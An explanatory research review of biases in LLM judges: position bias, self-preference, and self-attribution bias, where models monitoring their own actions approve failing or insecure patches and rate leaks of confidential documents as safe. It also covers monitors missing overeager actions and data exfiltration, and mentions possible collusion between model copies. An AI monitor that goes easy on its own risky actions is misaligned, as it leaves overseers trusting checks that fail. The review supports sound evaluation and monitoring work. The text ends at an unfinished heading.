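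Norman and colleagues found that position bias varies widely between judges. Their main measure is the gap between the first position's win rate and 50%, which ranges from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The share of changed verdicts is more informative, because a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others can score near zero on the main measure. For the 17 judges with data on changed verdicts, the share ranges from 3.5% to 18.9% on MT-Bench and from 2.0% to 38.0% on JudgeBench.

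These figures include verdicts that would have changed by chance, even with an identical prompt. Zarei and colleagues repeated some of their prompts unchanged, using the version with the summaries before the article, which gives an estimate of how much each model's rate of changed verdicts exceeds chance. The excess is about 44 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini (out of the 46% of verdicts that changed), 36 for GPT-5-mini (out of 49%), 29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 (out of 33%) and 9 for gpt-oss-120b (out of 24%). Chance explains most of the changes for gpt-oss-120b and very few for GPT-4o-mini.

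The same problem affects comparisons between the judges in Norman et al. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B changed 18.9% of its verdicts after a swap and MiniMax M2.7 changed 18.1%. Qwen almost never changed a verdict on a repeat, so nearly all of its changes come from the order. MiniMax's consistency score implies that it changes roughly 11% of its verdicts on a repeat, so the order accounts for about 7 points.

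**Forced choice.** A judge that sees no difference between two answers but has to pick one may fall back on their position. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices cannot reveal how many pairs are ties. A missing tie option can't explain why the studies' results differ, because Lukassen and colleagues didn't allow ties either, and Ai and colleagues allowed them.

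When Zarei and colleagues added a tie option, the share of pairs that got different verdicts in the two orders rose in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed its preference in 13% of pairs, down from 27%, but in another 26% it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, but with the article first, adding the option still raised its reversals from 53% to 70%.

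Several models appear as judges in more than one study, so we can compare the same judge on different material. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed when the order of the two answers was swapped, including changes due to chance.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Equal-length summaries | Same answer, advertisement moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7 | 38.0 | 28 to 46 | – |
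| gpt-oss-120b | 5.2 | 11.5 | 24 to 25 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 | – | about 25 or more |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 | – | about 25 or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 2.0 | – | about 25 or more |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro change fewer than 4% of their verdicts on both general benchmarks, but about a quarter or more on pairs that differ only in where an advertisement appears. The studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but such a large gap suggests that the similarity of the pair matters most. The judge also matters, since DeepSeek-V3.1 reverses twice as many verdicts as gpt-oss-120b on the same summaries when the article comes first.

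How close two answers seem in quality also depends on which errors the judge can detect. When the order of the answers was swapped, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is wrong. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, changed fewer verdicts there than on MT-Bench. A judge that finds the error has a reason to choose the same answer in either order.

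Zarei and colleagues also suspect that position decides the verdict when a judge can't find a difference in quality. Their check gives little direct support for this, because the pairs with reversed verdicts were hardly more similar in wording or structure than the others. However, all of their pairs were close to paraphrases, so there was little variation for the check to detect.

They also found that the favoured position depends on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 1%. With the article last, these figures were 7% and 26%. A position bias measured with one prompt layout may therefore reverse in another.

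Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order and had the language models explain their choice before giving a verdict. Zarei and colleagues gave no such instruction and asked only for the verdict. The instruction alone can't be enough, because GPT-4o and the typed decision models received it too.

Written reasoning may help more. In another experiment, Zarei and colleagues had the judges assess each summary separately in writing and then compare the two on four criteria, with ties allowed. The two orders disagreed 44% to 65% less often than when the judges used the same criteria without written assessments or the tie option. But both orders produced a tie in 51% to 67% of comparisons and the same winner in only 9% to 29%.

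The small order effects found in 2026 are therefore a poor guide for a developer comparing two slightly different versions of the same chatbot. The two versions will give many answers that are nearly alike, and the order of such answers can still decide the verdict.

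## Whether judges favour their own answers

A developer who compares several chatbots often uses one of them as the judge. If the judge picks its own answer, it may be favouring itself, or its answer may be the best one. The number of times it picks its own answers doesn't measure self-preference, because a fair judge should also pick the best model's answers most of the time. Self-preference is only the part of that number that the quality of the answers doesn't explain.

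### How a 70% self-choice rate shrinks

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. Three other models, which wrote none of the answers, prefer the judge's answers on 60 of the questions. The judge's surplus is then 10 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call the outside verdicts gold judgments and use this surplus as their measure of self-preference. It rests on a standard model of pairwise choice:

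P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here δ is the gap in quality between the two answers and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, which is 0 for a fair judge. In the example, a bias of about 0.44 raises the rate from 60% to 70%. The same bias would raise a rate of 95% only to about 97%, so the surplus understates the bias when one model is far stronger than the other.

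Accounting for answer quality can reverse an apparent self-preference. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%. But Qwen won 54.5% under the gold judgments, so it slightly underrated its own answers. The gold judgments are also imperfect, as they agreed with human judgments 74% of the time on 100 comparisons.

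The surplus also mixes favouritism with ordinary mistakes. Suppose the judge in the example picks its own answer on 54 of the 60 questions where that answer is better, and on 16 of the 40 where it is worse. Those 16 votes are wrong, but not necessarily because of favouritism. A judge that couldn't solve a question will often fail to see which of two answers to it is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore add a control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Where the judge's answer is worse than the rival's, they replace it with another model's answer that is also worse, and ask the judge again. If the judge picks the replacement on 14 of the 40 questions, only 2 of its 16 wrong votes count as self-preference. That is 5 percentage points on the 40 questions where the judge did worse, compared with the original figure of 70% across all 100.

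Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier papers with this control. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded it, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The 10.4% appears to be an average over 50 combinations of judge and task, in which negative results offset positive ones, so the share is much higher for some judges.

The control also reverses a conclusion about size. Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the surplus was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. With the control, the smaller model has no self-preference (−0.2 points) and the larger one has 9.2 points. The smaller model picks the worse answer half the time, whether that answer is its own or another model's. In the first test, its answers were compared with those of a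 70-billion-parameter model, which were probably better nearly every time, so choosing at random would be enough to produce a large surplus.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the self-preference left after the control grows from 3 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19 for Qwen2.5-72B. Making the same mistake again when grading probably doesn't fully explain why a judge votes for its own wrong option, because the results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements with the same wrong answer.

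### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that models favour their own text because they recognise it. In tests of three models on news summaries, the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a rival explanation in the same year that needs no recognition. In their tests, judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

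perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model tends to write tokens it gives a high probability. On this account, a judge favours its own answers because they have low perplexity, and would favour another model's text just as much if its perplexity were equally low.

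Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in one shared style, and Llama-3.1-8B's surplus fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. This result fits both explanations, because rewriting makes an answer harder to recognise and also less familiar.

When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the news summaries, the favouritism disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo picked their own worse summaries 47% to 50% of the time, and picked other models' worse summaries about 20 points more often. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so this result also depends on its judgements of quality.

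*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Twelve judges answered yes-or-no questions about whether an output met a criterion. A program could check the answers for two of the three benchmarks, IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems with tests. The third, HealthBench, has medical conversations and criteria written by people, and the researchers used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. They measured how often each judge passed outputs that had failed the criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

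| Outputs compared | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own shortest quarter | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Judge's own longest quarter | 5.32 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Quarter with the lowest perplexity for the judge | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Own outputs that the judge recognised | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Own outputs that the judge did not recognise | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |

(The rows on length cover all twelve judges, the others only the nine with open weights.)

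Familiarity can't explain all of the effect on code, because a ratio of 1.48 remains among the outputs that the judge found most predictable. On the other two benchmarks, little or nothing remains among such outputs. At higher perplexity, a judge has too few outputs of its own for a reliable comparison. Length also matters on code and medical conversations, where self-preference is absent for a judge's shortest outputs and largest for its longest, perhaps because long outputs are harder to check.

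The code results differ most between outputs the judges said they had written and outputs they said they had not. Judges were too generous to the first group and slightly too harsh on the second. This supports Panickssery and colleagues, but a judge may claim code because it looks correct. If so, mistaking faulty code for correct code would lead the judge both to claim it and to pass it.

GPT-5 had the largest ratio on code. It passed 38% of its own answers on tests it had failed, and 1.9% of unrelated models' answers on tests they had failed, a ratio of 20. Strong models make subtler mistakes, so the researchers also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's.

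Part of this may be shared misunderstanding. A model that misreads a problem writes the wrong program, and if it misreads the problem in the same way as a judge, the program looks right. The results for gpt-oss-120b, which comes from the same company as GPT-5, fit this explanation. Its ratio was 6 for its own code but 9 for GPT-5's, and a preference for its own work wouldn't explain why it judged GPT-5's code more leniently.

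On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than the reference did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Of the other eleven judges, only the two Claude models overrated GPT-5, by 1 and 2 points, so a general tendency among judges to overrate GPT-5 can't explain the extra points it gave itself. Some judges are harsher on their own answers. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was less likely to overlook its own failures than those of unrelated models (a ratio of 0.71).

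### A taste that models share

A judge can also favour its own text because it favours model-written text in general. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time.

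The same five models wrote the descriptions and judged them, which gives a complete grid of writers and judges. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the grid to look for an extra preference for a judge's own text:

y(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j]

Here y is the share of comparisons in which judge j chooses writer i's text over the human text, and μ is a constant. The term aᵢ is the general appeal of writer i, and bⱼ is judge j's general leaning towards model-written text. The last term adds γ only when writer and judge are the same model, so γ measures how much a judge favours its own text beyond what the other terms explain.

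Across all three kinds of text, the average premium (γ) was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points. It therefore makes a large average premium unlikely but can't rule out a small one. The premium for films alone was 5.4 points, but that could be due to chance. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, declares an interest, but the counts behind the analysis are public.

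Self-preference can average near zero across judges even when individual judges are biased in opposite directions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer whichever came first in 74% of pairs, 31 percentage points above its baseline, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, 23 percentage points below its baseline.

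Authorship may not explain all of these differences. The baseline is how often the judge picks one designated answer, in both orders, from a pair by two other models. Either answer can be the designated one, so the baseline mainly measures how often the judge has a firm preference. If every judge likes LongCat's style, LongCat's score will be high even if it doesn't especially favour its own work. The paired answers may also differ in quality, since the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer.

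Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models choose story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 elements. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's among the best. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the researchers found that judges favoured their own selections by an average of 0.003 points.

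That figure leaves out two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost every selection one of two neighbouring scores. With them included, the bonus is 0.18. A further analysis of all ten judges, which let the bias differ between them, found no significant average bonus but large differences between judges. This is compatible with the mixed results of Yang and colleagues.

Each of these designs removes some explanations and leaves others:

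| Design | What it removes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: compare self-choices with outside judges' choices | Better answers | Random or poor judging |
| Roytburg and colleagues: replace a losing answer with another model's | Poor judging of hard questions | A style that all judges like |
| Pombal and colleagues: compare errors on own and others' failed outputs | General leniency | Misunderstandings that judge and writer share |
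| Yang and colleagues: use pairs with nearly equal scores | Large gaps in quality | A style that all judges like |
| Żatuchin: use a full grid of writers and judges | The general appeal of each writer | Opposite biases that cancel; premiums below about 3 points |
| Chae and colleagues: judge selections instead of prose | Writing style | Judges may have nothing to recognise |

The last limitation matters for the dispute about causes. A simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so each model had a recognisable pattern. The judges may not have noticed it. The test is therefore evidence against a general liking for familiar choices, but it provides little evidence about judges that recognise their own prose.

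### When the prompt names the author

A judge doesn't need to recognise its own answer if the prompt states who wrote it. Chae and colleagues tested this case with pairs of selections that the judge had scored nearly equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They showed each selection separately, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so each label was true half the time.

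Judges scored answers 0.43 points higher when they were labelled "own" than when they were labelled "other". The effect was the same whether the label was true or false, and the real author made no difference to the score. The table shows the difference between the score under each label and the same judge's blind rating.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
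| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

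All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's, but the gap arose in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 added points to work it believed was its own, while GPT-5.5 deducted points from work it believed was another model's. A judge's preference when it doesn't know the author doesn't predict the effect of the label. Qwen3.6-35B rated its own selections 0.90 points below the others under that condition, yet it has the largest gap between labels in the table.

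Story selections have no correct score, which probably gives a label more influence. A repeat of the test used research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in one style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, and the scores for novelty and excitement by slightly more. It lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label doesn't make a judge more generous on every criterion. Nobody has yet run this test on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths.

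Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with real model names, in which the name Claude raised scores from every judge, including judges made by other companies. The labels "your own" and "another language model" isolate the distinction between self and other because they don't carry a particular model's reputation. Developers often introduce this distinction unintentionally, for instance when they ask a model to score "your previous draft" before improving it.

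Anthropic tests its own models for this bias before release. In April 2026 it published a system card (a report on a new model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of that card, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a bias below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell between Haiku and the other two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same newer model with different safeguards, also has a section on "self-recognition bias".

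A bias of 0.2 points would be about 2% of Anthropic's scale, while the 0.30-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on story selections is 5% of the range from 1 to 7. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. Anthropic's test also uses the name Claude, so it combines self-preference with reputation. Neither test covers an agent that finds its own action in an earlier turn, or a judge whose low score could get another model shut down.

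## How monitors rate actions they have just taken

An AI agent often has to assess something it has just done or is about to do. For example, a coding agent might review its own patch (a set of changes to a program), or an office assistant might rate the risk of an email before sending it. In self-monitoring, the same model both acts and judges whether the action is acceptable. The simplest way to set this up is to ask the model a follow-up question in the same conversation. This also takes little extra computation, because the provider can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation.

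AI products often review their own code on GitHub, where programmers submit changes as pull requests for others to check. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 pull requests that AI products had both written and reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product did both, though not necessarily with the same model or in the same conversation. A lenient review does more damage if the reviewer can approve the code. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve any, whereas GitHub's reviewer agent can approve pull requests.

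### One action in three places

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the assistant, which is the model itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate actions in three formats:

- **Fresh user turn.** A new conversation starts with a user message that contains the action and asks for a rating.
- **Earlier assistant turn.** The action appears as the assistant's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
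- **Same turn.** The model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

Self-attribution bias means rating an action more favourably in the second or third format than in the first. The researchers also varied the source of the action, sometimes inserting another model's work into the assistant's turn. If the format alone raised scores, it would raise them for those actions too.

The paper counts ten models but lists eleven, from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The main tasks were these:

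| Task | Who produced the actions | What the monitor gave |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing reported bugs in real software | The monitor or another model | Correctness score |
| Fixing bugs in files with planted comments that encourage insecure code | The monitor or another model | Risk score or approval |
| 200 computer-use scenarios, half with phishing or scam emails | Not the monitor | Risk score |
| Handling company email, with a chance to leak confidential documents | The monitor | Risk score |

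For the first task, the researchers chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. For the second, they kept only patches in which the model had followed the planted comment and written insecure code.

### Lower ratings of risk, higher ratings of bad code

Bug fixing gives the clearest measurement, because the software's own tests show which patches work. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the scores separate passing from failing patches with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a random passing patch scores higher than a random failing one, with ties counted as half:

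AUROC = P(S_pass > S_fail) + ½ P(S_pass = S_fail)

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Where the patch appears | Monitor's own patches | Another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh user turn | 0.99 | – |
| Earlier assistant turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

When rating its own patches, the monitor ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly if the patches appeared in a fresh turn, 8 if they were in an earlier assistant turn and 11 if they were in the same turn as the rating. The paper's text identifies this monitor as Claude Sonnet 4, but according to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, part of the difference between the two columns may come from using different monitors, but that wouldn't explain the drop within the first column.

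A monitor is worse at telling passing patches from failing ones when the conversation presents the patches as its own, because the failing patches' scores rise more. In one setting with insecure code, the monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch presented this way.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh turn, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but five to ten times as frequent as reversals in the opposite direction. Random variation alone would produce both equally often.

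When the researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason about the risk of insecure code, the bias showed no consistent change, though it shrank with longer reasoning in some cases. They suggest this happened because the software removes the reasoning from the conversation afterwards, so what remains looks less like the model's own output.

### Place in the conversation and stated authorship

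Telling a monitor in a fresh turn that it wrote an insecure patch had little effect. For a given model, average scores were typically within 0.5 points of each other out of ten, whether the prompt named the monitor, another model or nobody as the author. These differences are up to 5% of the scale, not far below the 7% effect of the labels that Chae and colleagues attached to story selections. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The coding result stands out because scores moved much further when the patch was in the assistant's turn.

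In a blog post about the work, *Self attribution bias: when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, the researchers add that models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches when both appeared in a fresh turn. Pombal and colleagues, however, found such leniency, most strongly in GPT-5, though they asked about single tests rather than overall quality.

Whether models report errors in their reasoning also depends on where the errors appear. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the wrong step word for word as a user message, a calculator's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements significantly increased how often the model explicitly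 rejected the error, and the best placement raised this rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4 on maths, the rate rose from 53% to 93%.

Each combination had only 30 problems, and repeating a claim may draw attention to it. In a further test with one model, part of the rise came from setting the repeated claim apart from the surrounding text, and only the rest came from its role. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so the test measures what they report more than what they can detect. For a monitor, though, failing to report an error it has noticed still counts as a miss.

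These errors were planted, so where they appeared mattered even though the model had not made them. In Khullar and colleagues' bug-fixing task, however, the effect was often weak or absent when another model had written the patch. They suspect that a model somehow recognises its own output, but they did not establish the mechanism.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points to a different cause, which is seeing the reasoning behind an answer. Judges that had just written an answer passed about as many answers as outside judges that could read the reasoning, while outside judges that could not read it passed a very different number. A monitor in the same conversation may therefore be misled by the argument for an action, whoever wrote it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Khullar and colleagues still found the bias when the reasoning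 was no longer in the conversation.

Khullar and colleagues consider it very unlikely that these models deliberately collude by covering for other copies of themselves, although the leniency looks like collusion. A monitor's leniency is therefore weak evidence of a hidden plan, and a model without such a plan can still monitor itself poorly.

### An approval threshold that fails in use

Developers usually validate a monitor on a fixed set of labelled actions produced by other models or people. The set is reusable and makes monitors easy to compare. But if a monitor is biased mainly when rating its own actions, it can pass this test and then fail in use.

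Suppose a team wants its coding agent to merge its own patches if it scores them highly enough. The team inserts another model's patches into the assistant's turn and collects scores. Passing patches average 8.0 and failing ones 4.7, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then

Φ((8.0 − 4.7) / √2) = 0.99

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The team sets the threshold at 6.35, which approves 95% of the passing patches and 5% of the failing ones.

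In use, the agent scores its own patches. Passing patches still average 8.0, but failing ones now average 6.25, which lowers the AUROC to 0.89. At the same threshold, the agent approves 46% of the failing patches. If it writes 1,000 patches and 200 of them are faulty, it merges 92 of the faulty ones instead of the 10 the team expected. The overall approval rate rises only from 77% to 85%, which the team might take as a sign of good work.

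| | Fixed set, threshold 6.35 | Live, threshold 6.35 | Live, threshold 7.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing patches approved | 95% | 95% | 54% |
| Failing patches approved | 5% | 46% | 5% |

Raising the threshold to 7.9 brings the share of approved failures back to 5%, but the agent then rejects almost half of its good patches. The failing patches' scores have moved closer to those of the passing ones, and no threshold can undo that. If all scores had risen by the same amount, the team could have raised the threshold to match without rejecting more good patches. Showing the patch in a fresh conversation might restore the separation, since the AUROC for the monitor's own patches was 0.99 there. Khullar and colleagues recommend this, and they advise developers who keep the follow-up question not to rely mainly on fixed sets of other models' actions.

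Some code is harder to check than other code, even in a fresh conversation. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as the code writer, Codex, but has a different task. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code. Authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human ones. The bugs that remain in Codex's code may be harder for the same model to see, though OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both.

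The companies' newer action monitors also run separately from the agent, but their developers still have few real examples of harm to validate them with. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that OpenAI's monitor approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real internal traffic. Dangerous requests are rare in that traffic, so the researchers measured safety on synthetic cases, where the monitor stopped 90.3% of overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user authorised).

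Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for its coding agent that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Adding those two made the monitor worse on a test set of overeager actions. Without them, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders and 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for real overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The two sets also contain different kinds of action, so the gap doesn't show that the synthetic cases are unrealistic.

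Anthropic has since turned this monitor on by default for most of its subscribers. In the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company reports a 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks and warns against taking it as the rate on real traffic.

### Weaker effects and newer models

The bias did not appear for every combination of model and task. When Khullar and colleagues presented essays by others as the model's own, seven of ten models rated them as more harmful on average. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points stricter for Gemma 3 27B. In the computer-use scenarios, however, ratings became more lenient even though the monitor had not produced the actions, so a fixed set can sometimes reveal the bias. An earlier workshop version, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click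 a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks were short. The researchers did not test long sessions with many actions, where software may also summarise earlier turns. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of all three formats on the leading models of late 2026. Related tests give mixed results.

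*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no bias when models considered corrections to their own drafts. A program had confirmed that each draft broke an IFEval instruction and that the correction fixed it. Models rejected 15.3% of the corrections in the conversation where they had written the draft, while other models rejected 20.4% in a new conversation. The test used 85 drafts from four older or smaller models and can't exclude a difference below about 13 percentage points. The task was also easier than monitoring, because the proposed correction pointed to the fault.

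*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports the closest test on a 2026 model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, documents and scripts), and Song added five errors to each. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of reported problems that are real with the share of errors found. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly below the new session.

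This is weak evidence against self-attribution bias, because the model had not made the errors itself, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias to be weakest in that case. Song also excluded a run whose results could not be verified, and then withdrew the first version's claim of a clear advantage over a single review in the original session.

Agents in late 2026 still miss many of their own mistakes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, yet missed many wrong solutions. When a check exposed a mistake, they fixed it only about half the time. The study doesn't compare these checks with checks in a fresh conversation, so the missed mistakes may simply have been hard to find.

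*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares self-checks with a separate reviewer. On one benchmark, the best self-checking design raised the share of solved tasks by 6.0 points and the best separate reviewer raised it by 9.5. On another, the gains were almost equal, at 6.2 and 6.6 points. Reviewers that saw only the task and the changes also helped more than those that read the agent's whole record. In one comparison, the gain was 21.2 points with the shorter input and 13.2 with the whole record. A separate reviewer may therefore do better partly because it has less to read, not only because the work no longer appears as its own.

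## How earlier messages and other opinions in view affect a verdict

A separate reviewer has less to read than an agent that checks its own work, but its prompt usually still contains more than the work itself. Developers often have a judge assess many items in one conversation to save money. The prompt may also include the score of an earlier draft, the discussion among a group of agents that produced an answer, or an earlier reviewer's note on an agent's record. Only some of this information should affect the verdict.

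### Verdicts on other items

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model's earlier judgments affect its next one. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each model judged 63 items in a new conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 judgments of other items. The earlier answers were accurate, and 90%, 50% or 10% of them were "no". Temkit ran each condition ten times and compared the most common verdicts.

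The history changed the most common verdict in 15.3% of cases (29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals). Some of these changes were due to chance, but Temkit did not rerun the new conversations to measure how many. Fifty earlier judgments had about the same effect as five. In standardised terms, the effect was more than twice as large for items on which a model often gave conflicting verdicts in new conversations as for items on which it never did.

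The direction of the change is less clear. Temkit lists as a main finding that verdicts move towards the answers in the history, but by the paper's formula, every kind of history made the judges more lenient. "No" became 11 percentage points less common after a mostly negative history and 10 points less common after a balanced one, while "yes" became 5 points more common after a mostly positive one. Two other results are consistent with this. Mostly negative and mostly positive histories both raised the probability of "yes" in the two models whose probabilities Temkit measured. GPT-4.1 Nano also rejected certain rude comments ten times out of ten in a new conversation, but accepted them ten times out of ten after a mostly negative history.

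An older experiment, in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), found a contrast effect in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to rate documents as less relevant after a run of highly relevant ones. Contrast could explain why leniency grew more after negative judgments than after positive ones, but not why it also grew after positive ones.

Most of the effect comes from the earlier judgments rather than the length of the conversation. On the code items, a balanced history of 50 judgments shifted GPT-4.1 Nano's verdicts by 30 points and Llama 3.2 3B's by 45. When Temkit replaced the judgments with factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shifts shrank to 5 and 18 points. Starting a new conversation for each item removes the problem but costs more.

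### Earlier scores for the same answer

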